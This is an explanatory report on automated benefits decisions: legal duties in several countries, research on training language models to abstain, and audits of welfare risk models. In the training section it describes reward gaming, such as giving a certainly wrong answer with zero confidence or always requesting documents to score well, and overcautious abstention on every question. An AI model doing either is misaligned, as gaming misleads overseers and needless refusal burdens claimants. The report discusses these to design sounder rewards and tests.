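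The *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) from Australia's Office of Parliamentary Counsel tells officials preparing new laws that a computer needs express legislative authority to make an administrative decision. The Office also expects such laws to contain safeguards and transparency requirements, and usually to treat a minister or senior official as the decision-maker. This helps identify who is responsible, but authority to use a computer is weak protection. Social security law already let computer programs make decisions during Robodebt, but the debts calculated from averaged income were still unlawful.

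Disclosure is poor too. The information commissioner's office checked the websites of 23 agencies authorised to automate decisions and found that only four disclosed that they did so, iTnews reports. From 10 December 2026, organisations under the Privacy Act will have to cover automated decisions in their privacy policies, according to the Attorney-General's Department. The duty also applies when a program does something "substantially and directly related" to a decision that could significantly affect someone, according to techpartner.news' *OAIC seeking input on incoming automated decision-making obligation*. This could include producing a risk score that a caseworker uses. But a claimant cannot learn from a general privacy policy whether software played a part in her own case.

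Kate Chaney introduced a stronger bill on 7 September 2026. According to her statement, it would require transparency about where agencies use automation, human oversight and override for high-risk decisions, and a right to fast review (*Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026*, 2026). It would also create a public register under the Commonwealth Ombudsman (*Push for path to appeal computer determined health care*, 2026). According to a machine-written summary on the parliamentary tracking site OPAX, agencies generally could not automate discretionary judgements (*Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026*, 2026).

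The bill is unlikely to pass without government support. OPAX records no progress since the day Chaney introduced it, and four of the five other bills listed under her name have dropped off the parliamentary agenda. The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* reports that Chaney told parliament the government had implemented neither of the Royal Commission's recommendations on automation.

Parliament has moved the other way on disability support. In July, iTnews reported that the NDIS reform bill would let computers make "evaluative determinations", decisions that involve discretion or judgement. Ed Santow, a former human rights commissioner, warned that automated decisions would become harder to review. In August, Weisenberger (2026) reported in *Robodebt encore?* that the bill had passed.

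### Whether any duty requires a statement of uncertainty

| Duty | Who owes it to whom | In force in December 2026? | What it requires about uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards for solely automated decisions (EU and UK) | Agency to claimant | Yes | Steps to limit errors, but no statement of doubt |
| Explanation under the GDPR | Agency to claimant | Yes | Nothing explicit |
| Explanation under Article 86 of the AI Act | Agency to claimant | Unclear | Nothing explicit |
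| High-risk rules of the AI Act | Developer to agency; agency to claimants and regulators | No, from 2 December 2027 | The system's general accuracy |
| Notice and hearing (US) | State agency to recipient | Yes | Reasons and evidence |
| Verification of matched data (US) | Agency to recipient | Yes | A check before the cut |
| Human review under vendors' policies | Agency to vendor | Yes, by contract | Nothing |
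| Automated decisions in privacy policies (Australia) | Agencies to the public | From 10 December 2026 | Nothing |

The AI Act comes closest to requiring that these systems expose uncertainty. A developer will have to state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, along with known circumstances that could reduce it. But an agency that reads "94% accurate" cannot tell which cases are in the other 6%, and the claimant does not receive the instructions. The Act also requires that overseers be able to interpret the output correctly. One could reasonably argue that a caseworker cannot do this for "overpaid by A$5,850" without knowing that the earnings in 13 fortnights are unverified, but the Act does not say so explicitly.

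Under the GDPR, a claimant who disputes the accuracy of her data can ask the agency to restrict its use while it checks, although national law can limit this right. The data is marked as uncertain only after she has discovered the problem. EU law requires police to distinguish, as far as possible, between personal data based on facts and data based on personal assessments. The GDPR places no equivalent duty on benefits agencies, even though their data can include both records, such as payslips, and estimates, such as averaged incomes.

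American matching law instead requires the agency to resolve doubt about a match by verifying the records. A federal oversight board can waive verification for some benefit records, but only if it has "a high degree of confidence" that they are accurate. The board makes that judgement about a whole matching program, so the claimant still does not learn how reliable her own match is.

A legislature could fill the gap by requiring notices to also list each unverified fact that could change the decision or the amount, along with the evidence that would settle it. The law would have to require specific facts, or agencies would add a standard sentence to every letter saying that some information may be incomplete.

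## Training models to state doubt, abstain and ask for evidence

An agency's notice can list unverified facts only if staff or software have identified them. Language models often miss them, as the test on Colorado unemployment claims showed. Developers can train a model to do better, but they first have to define the desired behaviour precisely enough to test for it.

### A specification that staff can test

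| Rule for the model | How to test it |
|---|---|
| Name the missing fact | Remove the only payslip for March. The output must name March earnings; "more information needed" fails. |
| Ask for it | The output must request a document that would settle the fact, and offer an alternative if the claimant can't get it. |
| Never fill a gap by assumption | Supply only an annual total. The output must not contain a figure for any fortnight. |
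| Cite the rule applied | The cited section must exist, cover the dates in question and lead to the stated result. |
| Refer adverse findings | Every proposed refusal, cut, suspension or debt must go to an official, however high the model's confidence. |
| Report a changed or conflicting rule | Supply two versions of an income limit. The output must give both, with their dates. |

Ordinary code can send every proposed debt to an official and check that a cited section exists, without relying on the model. Recognising that a fact is missing is harder, and most research on training addresses some version of that problem. Tests of this ability need complete files as well as incomplete ones, and any request for documents on a complete file should count as an error. Otherwise a model could score well by always asking for more documents.

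### Why models learn to guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare language models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A student with even a 5% chance of being right should guess rather than leave a blank. Nine of the ten popular AI benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know", and one gives partial credit.

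Developers often use the same scoring in reinforcement learning, where a program scores a model's answers and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Training on human preferences can make this worse because people often prefer confident answers to hedged ones, as *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out.

A penalty for wrong answers changes the incentive. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *k* points. A model with probability *q* of being right can expect *q* − *k*(1 − *q*) points from answering, which is more than zero only if

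*q* > *k* ÷ (1 + *k*).

With *k* = 1, answering pays above 50% confidence, and with *k* = 9, it pays above 90%. Kalai and colleagues want benchmarks to state the threshold in their instructions. (They give a penalty of 2 for a 75% threshold, but their own formula gives 3.)

A benefits agency would need different penalties for wrong denials and wrong grants. At the invented costs used earlier, a correct automatic denial saves a $60 review, while a wrong one costs $2,940 more than the review would have. The penalty *k* is the ratio of these amounts, 49, which gives a confidence threshold of 98%. For automatic grants, *k* is about 7 and the threshold is 88%. A single penalty would make the model either too cautious about granting benefits or too ready to deny them.

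Just telling a model about the penalty for wrong answers may not work. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) tested 11 of the leading models of the time on questions in school mathematics, medicine and science, with stated penalties of up to 100 points. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and got more than 10% of answers wrong. At a penalty of 100, a model that answers every question and gets 10% wrong averages −9.1 points per question, so it would do better to answer nothing.

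Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma 27B, an open model from Google, was more responsive to instructions. It abstained more often when they stated a higher confidence threshold for answering, although its own confidence influenced whether it answered only about two-thirds as much as it should have. Without a stated threshold, it tended to answer unless its confidence was below about 39%.

### Why a Brier reward favours the true probability

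Developers can also reward a model for stating its confidence accurately. Let *p* be the true probability that an answer is right and *c* the confidence the model states. The Brier score is the squared gap between confidence and outcome, so its expected value is

*p*(1 − *c*)² + (1 − *p*)*c*² = (*c* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

For a given answer, only the first term on the right depends on the stated confidence. It is zero when *c* = *p*, so overstating and understating confidence both worsen the score.

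A model could still cheat by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating a confidence of zero, which results in a perfect Brier score. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, prevent this by adding a point for a right answer. The expected reward is then

*p* − (*c* − *p*)² − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*² − (*c* − *p*)².

When the model states its confidence accurately, its average score is *p*², where *p* is the chance that its answer is right, so it does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 70% chance of being right scores 0.49 points on average if the model states 70% confidence and about 0.43 if it states 95%.

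The logarithmic score, another common way to reward accurate probabilities, would not work here. An answer with a 50% chance of being right, given with 50% confidence, would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. The model would do better to give an answer it knew was wrong and report zero confidence, which would earn 0.

### What the training experiments achieved

Damani and colleagues tested their reward on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, using 20,000 questions whose answers each depend on two paragraphs. They kept both paragraphs for a third of the questions, removed one for another third and removed both for the rest, leaving irrelevant paragraphs in place. Training on correctness alone produced an expected calibration error of 0.37. The new reward cut it to 0.03 with nearly the same accuracy (62.1% against 63.0%). Prompting the model trained on correctness alone to analyse its uncertainty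 reduced the error only to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

On six other sets of questions, the calibration error was 0.21, compared with 0.46 after ordinary training. An error of 0.21 is still far too high for benefits decisions, because answers given with 90% confidence could be right only 69% of the time.

*RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) trained models on mathematics to rate their confidence in their reasoning as well as in the answer. On other subjects, Qwen2.5-7B's calibration error was 0.16, compared with 0.20 using the reward from Damani and colleagues. But the model's confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. If one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, the right one would have the higher confidence about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A caseworker could not use such figures to decide which files to check. The newer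 Qwen3-8B did better, at 69%.

Mohamadi and colleagues trained models to abstain instead. The table shows their results for Qwen3.5-4B on difficult mathematics problems.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | Almost never |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | About 6% |
| 10 | About 63% | 2.75% | 34% |

The small penalty removed nearly half of the wrong answers and lost only one right answer in 100. The large penalty removed about nine wrong answers in 100 but lost about 26 right ones. On logic puzzles, a smaller model trained with a penalty of 20 learned to abstain every time. A penalty of 49 for false denials might well have the same effect, although a model that referred claims to a person instead of ever denying them would be following the safer policy anyway.

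An agency that wanted separate thresholds for grants and denials could train two models. Stating the threshold in the prompt would be simpler, but when Mohamadi and colleagues trained one model to follow a stated penalty, its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 across the separately trained models.

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traced another team's failure to the training algorithm. The algorithm samples several answers to each question, subtracts the average score from each answer's score and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose half the answers are right and half are wrong. With a penalty of 1 for wrong answers, the scores are 1 and −1. With a penalty of 9, they are 1 and −9. The algorithm turns both pairs into 1 and −1, so the size of the penalty has no effect.

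He and colleagues removed the division and temporarily kept the large penalties that came with high targets, then gradually scaled them down to keep training stable. As the target accuracy in the prompt rose from 10% to 90%, their 4-billion-parameter model's abstention rate rose from 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 68% to 81%, still below the 90% target. On obscure factual questions, of which it could answer only about 5%, its accuracy fell short of the targets by an average of 38 percentage points. A benefits model might be similarly overconfident about a rule it had never encountered.

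*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) reports inconclusive results from using reinforcement learning to train models to abstain, but better results from a separately trained selector that decides which of a model's answers to show. An agency might also prefer a selector because it could adjust the selector without retraining the model.

### Whether caution carries over to new subjects

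An agency's files differ from the mathematics and trivia in most of these experiments, so the training has to carry over to new material. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) offers some evidence that it can. A model trained on mathematics also abstained on unanswerable questions about subjects such as history and medicine. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed and needless abstentions, ranged from 0.472 to 0.677 depending on one training setting. A standard Qwen3-4B model scored 0.590, so the trained model could do worse than the standard one if that setting was poorly chosen.

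The evidence for training on written examples is weaker. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites earlier findings that abstention learned this way transfers poorly and that later training for another purpose can erode it. An agency that retrains a model to write in its house style should therefore test again whether the model abstains when facts are missing.

Benefits claims depend on the rules and facts at a particular time, so questions about dates are especially relevant. In *When Silence Is Golden*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained small models to answer such questions from a text, or to give "No Answer" if the text didn't settle them. Models trained with reinforcement learning were 20% better at detecting unanswerable questions than those trained on examples alone. Reinforcement learning also made a 1.5-billion-parameter model more accurate than GPT-4o on this task. But both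 kinds of training risked making the models overconfident, and the researchers found a trade-off between overall accuracy and abstention.

These experiments used small models and no benefits cases. Larger models may transfer better, but an agency would have to show that on its own case files.

### Rewarding the right question

A caseworker who reads "I don't know" still has to work out what is missing. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to explain what was missing when it abstained. For an unanswerable question, the model earned 1 point if it abstained with a correct explanation, 0.3 if it abstained without one, and 0 if it answered. A second model judged the explanations. For an answerable question, the model earned 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and lost 1 point for abstaining. The trained model handled unanswerable questions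 much better than the original, and about as well as the much larger DeepSeek-R1.

Those rewards would be wrong for benefits decisions. Suppose a model estimates a probability *u* that a file lacks a critical fact, and that it decides complete files correctly 80% of the time. If it always asks the right question when something is missing, asking scores *u* − (1 − *u*) on average and deciding scores 0.8 × (1 − *u*). Asking scores higher only if *u* is above 64%, so even a model that estimates a payslip is probably missing could score higher by deciding the case without it. If the model also lost 9 points for deciding an incomplete file, the threshold would fall to about 15%.

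The share of unanswerable questions in training also affects how often a model abstains. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) trained AI agents that answer questions by searching for information. When 10% of the training questions were unanswerable, the agents refused 6% of test questions and their accuracy was 48%, about the same as with no unanswerable questions. At 30%, they refused 52% and accuracy fell to 31%. Liang and colleagues also used about 30% unanswerable questions but preserved performance on answerable ones, perhaps because they penalised needless abstention. Without such a penalty, an agency that trained a model on many incomplete files could ask half its claimants for unnecessary paperwork.

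### Where the right answers come from

All of these rewards require a correct answer to compare the output with. Mathematics problems have one, but a benefits file often contains only an official's decision, which may be wrong.

Past decisions are plentiful, but a model trained on them learns to predict what officials would do, including their mistakes.

Colorado's follow-up question tool shows a partial remedy. Magesh and colleagues trained its question-drafting model on 46,000 examples from claims handled by adjudicators whom managers considered among the most experienced. They also had a larger model rewrite the old questions to be clearer and more specific. These steps filter out some poor work, but the model can still learn bad habits that experienced staff share. The examples also don't show whether a question led to a correct decision.

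Appeal rulings often come from a closer look at the facts, but they cover only a small, unrepresentative share of cases. In the earlier example of Agency A, 75% of appealed denials were wrong, compared with 5% of all denials. A model trained only on appealed cases would greatly overestimate how often denials are wrong. It would also learn nothing from the cases of people who never saw their denial letter or felt unable to appeal.

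Quality control samples largely avoid these problems, but a state's sample of about 1,000 SNAP cases a year is small compared with the 20,000 to 30,000 examples in the experiments by Damani and He and their colleagues. Pooling all the states' samples would give about 50,000 cases, but some policies differ between states. A single state would do better to keep its sample for testing and use constructed cases for most of the training.

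The main SNAP sample also leaves out denied applicants, and the separate error rate for denials counts procedural faults as well as wrongful denials. Magesh and colleagues write that 44% of SNAP denials are incorrect, apparently overlooking that distinction. A developer who overlooked the distinction would train a model to treat a correct denial as a wrongful one because the notice was sent late. Auditors therefore need to record separately whether the outcome was right and whether the procedure was followed.

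Audit results can also be poor training targets because they may depend on evidence that was missing from the original file. Suppose an auditor discovers a second job that the claimant's file did not mention. Training a model to produce the auditor's benefit amount from the original file would reward it for guessing the extra income. The right answer for that file is the decision or request for evidence that its contents supported, and the auditor's amount becomes right only when the new evidence is added.

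### Changing one thing in a file

Gosciak and colleagues built a benchmark of 770 multiple-choice questions for the Los Angeles trial, and two auditors confirmed each answer. In 25 questions, the answer depends on the client's attributes. For example, an older client who receives Social Security can deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment, but a client aged 22 to 59 with no legally recognised disability cannot.

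The published dataset, cornellbgl's *SNAP_scenarios*, contains 500 of the questions and marks which attributes can change without affecting the answer. The researchers hold back the other 270 in case a model has already trained on the public ones. A tester can use the markings to check that a model's answer stays the same when an irrelevant attribute changes, and that its answer about medical travel changes when the client's age and disability status do.

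An agency should report the results for the 25 questions separately, because a model that ignored every client attribute could still answer the other 745 correctly and score 97%.

Each question has one correct option, so the benchmark does not test whether a model asks for missing facts. Testers could check for this by removing the client's age and disability status from the question about medical travel. The right response would then be to ask for those facts.

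The same method works on whole files. For the warehouse worker's suspected March overpayment of $180, the complete file contains her March pay stubs, which add up to her employer's figure of $1,900, and everything else needed to calculate her benefit.

| Version of the file | Right output |
|---|---|
| Complete | Propose a $180 debt, cite the income rule and refer the case to an official |
| March pay stubs removed | Propose no debt; ask for the stubs or other proof of March pay |
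| Second copy of one stub removed | Same as for the complete file |
| One stub replaced by two that disagree | Give both amounts and ask the employer which is right |
| Two versions of the earnings deduction supplied, with unclear dates | Give both versions and refer the question to the policy office |

When a complete file is paired with an incomplete one, a model should get credit only if it handles both correctly. A model that always asks for more evidence would get half of the files right but none of the pairs. In the Colorado test, GPT 5.2 was right in 85% of complete cases and 30% of incomplete ones. If the results within a pair were independent, it would get about 26% of pairs right. That would rise to 61% with the instruction to abstain when facts were missing, and to 79% with the system that checked each legal requirement.

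Deleting a document from a file can leave clues, such as a list of attachments that still mentions it. A model could learn to spot the clue instead of the missing fact, so testers should remove these clues and include files that were incomplete when they arrived. They should also keep some kinds of document out of training. If a model has learned to notice missing payslips, testers can then check whether it also notices a missing tenancy agreement.

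### Coded rules with a model to read the documents

An agency can also use a language model only to read the documents and fill in fields such as "gross pay, March". A rule engine then applies the law to those fields, so the model doesn't make the decision.

| Situation | A trained model decides | Coded rules decide; a model reads |
|---|---|---|
| A payslip is missing | It may assume a figure | The field stays empty and the calculation stops, unless the reader invents a figure |
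| The model reads a weekly payslip as monthly | The amount is wrong, though the model may state some doubt | The amount is wrong, and the arithmetic looks exact |
| A deduction changes on 1 October | The model may keep applying the old one | The result is right once staff enter the new rule, and wrong for everyone affected until then |
| The law asks whether a pay cut was "unreasonable" | The model can produce an answer, but one that reasonable adjudicators might dispute | The engine has no formula for it and has to refer the case |
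| A letter explains that a deposit was a gift for medicine | The model may take it into account | The letter has no effect unless the form has a field for it |

Coded rules are the better choice for income limits and benefit amounts, because an official can check each rule before it affects anyone and each step can include its citation. Language models can help write the code. In experiments with SNAP and Medicaid policies from seven states, the Beeck Center's *The Digital Benefits Network and Massive Data Institute Experiment with AI* found that the models did best with simple rules and detailed prompts, and that complex policies still required outside knowledge and human oversight. The researchers finished those tests in early 2025, so newer models may need less help.

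The document reader remains the weak point. If it fills in 12 fields and gets each one right 99% of the time, independently of the others, about 11% of files will contain at least one error. Developers should therefore train it to abstain, with outputs such as "not found" and "two documents disagree". The labels for this are also easier to get, because two clerks can check the gross pay on a payslip without deciding whether anyone was eligible or relying on past decisions and appeals.

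The rule engine can then work out which empty fields could change the benefit. If a field could hold any amount from $0 to $400, and a higher amount never raises the benefit, the engine can calculate the benefit at $0 and at $400 and request a document only if the results differ.

This method can't find a relevant fact if nobody created a field for it. A language model that reads the whole file could flag such facts, like a gift mentioned in a letter, for a caseworker without making the decision itself.

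## Auditing systems before and during use

A model can pass every test on invented case files and still do badly in an office where letters get lost and caseworkers are short of time. An agency has to reinvestigate real cases to learn how often the whole process goes wrong. It can begin before launch by running the new tool on live claims while staff decide without seeing the output, and it should keep reinvestigating cases for as long as the tool is in use.

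### How many cases to reinvestigate

Auditors should draw cases at random from all decisions, including denials and cases that no software flagged. For each case, they gather fresh evidence, interview the claimant and work out the correct result before looking at the agency's decision.

If a share *p* of denials is false, the number of denials they need for a 95% margin of error of *e* is roughly

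n = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *e*².

Estimating a false denial rate of 10% to within 2 percentage points takes 3.84 × 0.09 ÷ 0.0004, or about 865 cases. Halving the margin takes four times as many.

An audit sample can contain no errors even when an agency wrongly denies many claims. If 1% of denials are wrong, auditors who check 300 have about a 5% chance of finding none (0.99³⁰⁰). An agency that denies 100,000 claims a year could therefore pass such a check while wrongly refusing about 1,000 people.

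Auditors need to sample small groups separately. If shift workers make up 5% of denied applicants, a sample of 865 contains about 43 of them, and a 10% rate among them has a margin of error of 9 percentage points. Auditors can sample more shift workers and then give each one less weight in the overall figure.

Applicants whom auditors can't find may cause more uncertainty than the sample size. Suppose auditors reach 735 of the 865 applicants in a sample and find that 74 of them, about 10%, were entitled to the benefit. If none of the other 130 were entitled, the rate for the whole sample is 8.6%. If all of them were, it is 23.6%. Auditors should publish that range and spend money on finding the missing applicants. If each reinvestigation cost $500, an invented figure, all 865 would cost about $430,000, less than half of what Nevada pays for its risk scores.

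### Why flagged cases cannot test a risk model

Agencies often judge a risk model by the errors that officials find in the files it flags. Suppose two groups, A and B, each have 1,000 claimants and the same number of incorrect claims, but the model flags four times as many people in group A as in group B. Within each group, its flags are no more accurate than random selection.

| | Group A | Group B |
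|---|---|---|
| Incorrect claims | 100 | 100 |
| Claims flagged and checked | 200 | 50 |
| Errors found | 20 | 5 |
| Errors missed | 80 | 95 |

If the agency records unchecked claims as correct, its data show an error rate of 2% in group A and 0.5% in group B. A model trained on those data rates group A as four times as risky and flags more of its members. Officials then find still more errors in group A, which makes the model's predictions appear correct.

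Leaving unchecked claims out of the training data is better, because officials found errors in 10% of the checked claims in both groups. But the agency learns nothing about the 175 errors it missed. If the model never flags a certain kind of claim, no new example can correct the model. The agency also can't tell whether a 10% success rate is good until it checks some claims at random. Here, random checks would also find errors in 10% of claims.

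### Testing scores, traits, reviewers and records

Auditors can also use the random sample to check whether risk scores are calibrated for each group. Suppose the model gives 400 claims a 30% chance of error, and auditors find errors in 120 of them. The scores match the overall error rate, but they can still be wrong for particular groups. If 200 of the claims come from people with steady wages, and only 40 of those contain errors, the rate is 20% for steady earners and 40% for everyone else. The model then overstates the risk for steady earners and understates it for the rest.

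Auditors can test a system with pairs of cases that differ in only one trait, such as nationality. These tests need no new investigation, so auditors can run thousands of them. If the outputs differ, the test does not show which one is correct. It also does not show whether a related detail, such as language, has the same effect on the output as the trait itself.

Auditors can test the reviewers by planting known errors in the software's output, much as the Los Angeles trial used prepared wrong suggestions. If reviewers catch 40 of 100 planted errors, their true detection rate is probably between 30% and 50%. Auditors should also include correct outputs to see how many the reviewers wrongly change. The planted files must be fictitious, or the agency must withdraw them before anyone receives a letter.

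Finally, auditors can pick old decisions at random and try to reproduce them from the stored records. If they reproduce all 59 decisions in a sample, they can be 95% confident that the agency could reproduce at least 95% of its decisions. This tests only the records, so it would not have caught Robodebt's false debts, which the software would have reproduced every time.

### SNAP quality control as a working model

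The American food assistance program already reinvestigates random cases on a large scale, and auditors record the cause of each error. They might record that a caseworker mistyped a household's wages, which calls for a check on data entry, or that the agency ignored housing costs the household had reported, which calls for better training. An overall error rate would not show which remedy is needed.

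The federal government publishes much of this data, so outsiders can use it too. The Better Government Lab, for example, built the public risk model that Chohlas-Wood adapted.

The process measures wrongful denials poorly, and it also misses people who gave up before applying. Auditors disregard small errors, so a household underpaid by $50 a month loses $600 a year without affecting the error rate. The states conduct the reviews themselves, and because the results determine how much they may have to pay, they have a reason to be lenient.

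To audit a tool such as Michigan's case reader with the sample, a state would also need to record whether the tool had read each case, what it had flagged and which version was running. The state could then compare the errors the tool caught with those it missed. But 1,000 cases a year would allow only a rough comparison for any one type of error.

### Rotterdam: an audit from outside

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a machine learning model to choose about 1,000 of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate each year. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, spent two years trying to obtain a system like this from governments across Europe. Of the dozens of cities it contacted, only Rotterdam handed over both its code and the trained model. The city withheld the training data for privacy reasons, but accidentally included it in the code of some charts it sent.

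The model combined 500 decision trees and used 315 inputs, including caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. To test a trait such as gender, the journalists made two copies of the dataset, one listing everyone as a man and the other listing everyone as a woman, and scored both. They counted a person as flagged if the score was above the cutoff for the top tenth of scores in the original data.

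The model was 1.25 times as likely to flag women as men, and 2.2 times as likely to flag people with poor Dutch as people with good Dutch. When the journalists changed several traits at once, the model flagged migrant mothers more than five times as often as single Dutch men.

Comparing real groups gives different answers from changing a single field in people's records. Parents appeared among the highest scores 1.7 times as often as their share of the data would suggest, but giving everyone one child produced a factor of only 1.09. Most of the difference therefore came from things associated with being a parent, such as a past relationship. For women, comparing real groups partly hid the effect of gender. Their average score was 0.01 higher than men's, but changing only the gender field produced a gap of almost 0.02.

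The training data were also unrepresentative. About half of the people included had broken a rule, deliberately or not, compared with 21% in a random sample of recipients. Only 52 were under 27, whereas a representative dataset would have had about 880. Age was nevertheless the most important input, and young people got higher scores.

Rotterdam evaluated its model and found it 50% more accurate than random selection. If that means its flags were right 1.5 times as often as random ones, about 32% of the people it selected had broken a rule. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the results, called it "essentially random guessing". That is too harsh if the city's figure is right, but the gain was small for a system that sent investigators into people's homes.

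The journalists established that being a woman or a migrant raised a person's score. They could not test whether the model was wrong more often about these groups, because they didn't know which people in the data had broken a rule.

Their audit did not stop the system, because Rotterdam had already suspended it in 2021, after changing the inputs four times and failing to remove the bias that its own tests had found. The city's code included a program to check whether some groups were overrepresented among the highest scores, but Rotterdam confirmed that it had not used the program.

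### Amsterdam: a careful pilot that the city dropped

Amsterdam tried to avoid these problems in its Smart Check model, which picked out welfare applications for further investigation. The model used 15 data points, according to the city's public register entry, which also described an analysis of bias by age, country of birth and nationality. An employee checked each flagged application. The city consulted experts and people the program would affect.

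Early tests revealed bias in Amsterdam's model, and the city revised it. But some biases, including one against women, remained in a live pilot, and the city scrapped the system, according to 1619 Education's *Inside Amsterdam's 'Responsible' Algorithm* (2025). Tests on old cases may miss such problems because those cases involve people whom officials chose to investigate, while a live pilot scores everyone who applies.

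The city had also wanted the model to outperform human caseworkers, so the pilot set a standard the model could fail to meet. This made the pilot more useful than a test meant only to improve a system the city had already decided to keep. But dropping a model does not make the remaining process fair, because caseworkers who choose files themselves may be biased too. An agency should test their choices against a random sample in the same way.

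Amsterdam also let outsiders test its model without releasing personal data. Journalists at Lighthouse Reports spent eight months testing it. For tests that needed data on what investigators had found, the journalists designed the analysis, and the city ran it on its own computers and returned only totals. Outsiders have to trust the city to run these tests properly, though an official auditor could check this on site.

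### The UK's advances model

In the UK, people who claim Universal Credit, the main benefit for those on low incomes, can ask for an advance on their first payment and repay it later. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a machine learning model to flag requests that may be fraudulent. An official then approves or declines each flagged request.

Some of the design is good. According to *Universal Credit Advances Model*, DWP's entry in the government's register of algorithms, officials see neither the risk score nor whether the model referred the case. They also receive a random sample of low-risk requests, so DWP can learn about fraud the model misses.

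DWP's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), reports that the model is 2.9 times as effective at finding fraud as a random sample. It describes that sample as combining high-risk and low-risk requests "in equal proportions". If half of the sample were high-risk, the model could be at most twice as effective, so DWP presumably samples the same share of each group or adjusts for the difference.

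A more serious weakness is that DWP counts a referral as correct if the official refused the request. If the official wrongly refuses someone who needed the money, the mistake counts in the model's favour. Only reinvestigating refused requests could reveal such mistakes.

The assessment compares how often the model referred requests from each group and how often officials then refused them. The table applies the assessment's ratios to an invented baseline in which the model refers 100 of every 10,000 requests from each comparison group, and officials refuse 40 of those 100.

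| Group (compared with) | Referral ratio | Refusal ratio once referred | Referred | Refused | Cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 | 1 | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| Non-UK nationals (UK nationals) | 2.27 | 0.97 | 227 | 88 | 139 |
| Aged 55–65 (aged 35–44) | 2.80 | 0.58 | 280 | 65 | 215 |
| Couples (single claimants) | 0.83 | 0.24 | 83 | 8 | 75 |
| Reported an illness (did not) | 0.37 | 0.55 | 37 | 8 | 29 |

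On these assumptions, people aged 55 to 65 are more than three times as likely as those aged 35 to 44 to be referred and then cleared. DWP accepted that the model was working less well than expected for some age groups and promised to retrain it.

But DWP treated the result for couples as good because both ratios were below 1, which is a poor test. If the model worked equally well for both groups, the refusal ratio should be close to 1. Referrals of couples were right only about a quarter as often as referrals of single people. In the example, more couples than single people are referred and then cleared, even though the model refers fewer couples overall.

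DWP could not test for discrimination by race, disability or most other legally protected characteristics, because too few of the people referred had answered its optional questions about them. In *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, Trendall (2026) quotes Amnesty International's warning that DWP may have created systems that are "untestable for discrimination". DWP could reduce the problem by surveying a random sample of applicants and keeping their answers from the officials who decide their cases.

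Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reported that an earlier assessment, from February 2024, had already found disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. In 2025 DWP concluded that there were "minimal concerns" of discrimination and kept the model running. It emphasised that approved requests referred by the model were delayed by a median of only one day.

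The model's benefit also looks modest. Trendall reports that the model led officials to reject about 7,000 requests in three years and directly saved less than £5 million. DWP has not disclosed what the model cost, and it credits its other controls with preventing much more fraud.

### The live test on Universal Credit reviews

DWP is now testing AI on a much larger set of checks, called Targeted Case Reviews, in which staff examine existing Universal Credit claims to see whether the amount is right. In December 2024 a minister told Parliament that DWP did not use algorithmic risk scores to select claims for these reviews (reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Universal Credit*, 2024). On 19 November 2026, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that DWP was testing a model to select them. DWP says staff will make all the decisions.

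A month earlier, the MP Ben Spencer had asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation, how many of those referrals were upheld, and the rates by protected characteristic. The reply, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), was that DWP does not use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation". This may be literally accurate, since a Targeted Case Review checks for any kind of error, but the reply gave none of the figures Parliament would need to judge the new model.

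A sound test would send reviewers a mix of claims picked by the model and claims picked at random, without telling them which is which. If 20% of the random claims and 30% of the model's were wrong, DWP would need about 290 of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would need many more to compare groups of claimants. DWP should also count underpayments and appeals, and record proven errors separately from cases where it stopped payments because the claimant did not reply.

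### Who should audit, and with what powers

An agency's own staff know the system and can check it every month, but they may not want to find fault with it. The Stack's *Don't worry about machine learning bias, DWP tells concerned MPs* reports that a DWP director promised MPs that analysts from teams not running the system would oversee the fairness analyses. This helps, but the analysts still work for the same department. Hiring outsiders does not guarantee independence either. Disability News Service's *DWP forced to release report that includes ‘outrageous’ revelation* (2026) found that DWP's auditors of benefit assessment reports were seconded from the private companies that carried out the assessments.

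Even when an outside body has access to a system, the public may be unable to judge its findings. The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens in the UK, visited DWP to examine concerns about the advances model and saw classified information. In *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), it announced that nationality was not a risk factor in the model and that EU citizens faced no increased risk of disadvantage. It could not publish the evidence. Leaving nationality out of a model does not rule out disadvantage, because other inputs can stand in for it, and DWP's figures show that the model referred non-UK nationals more than twice as often. Those figures cover all foreign nationals, so EU citizens might have fared better, but readers cannot check this without the unpublished evidence.

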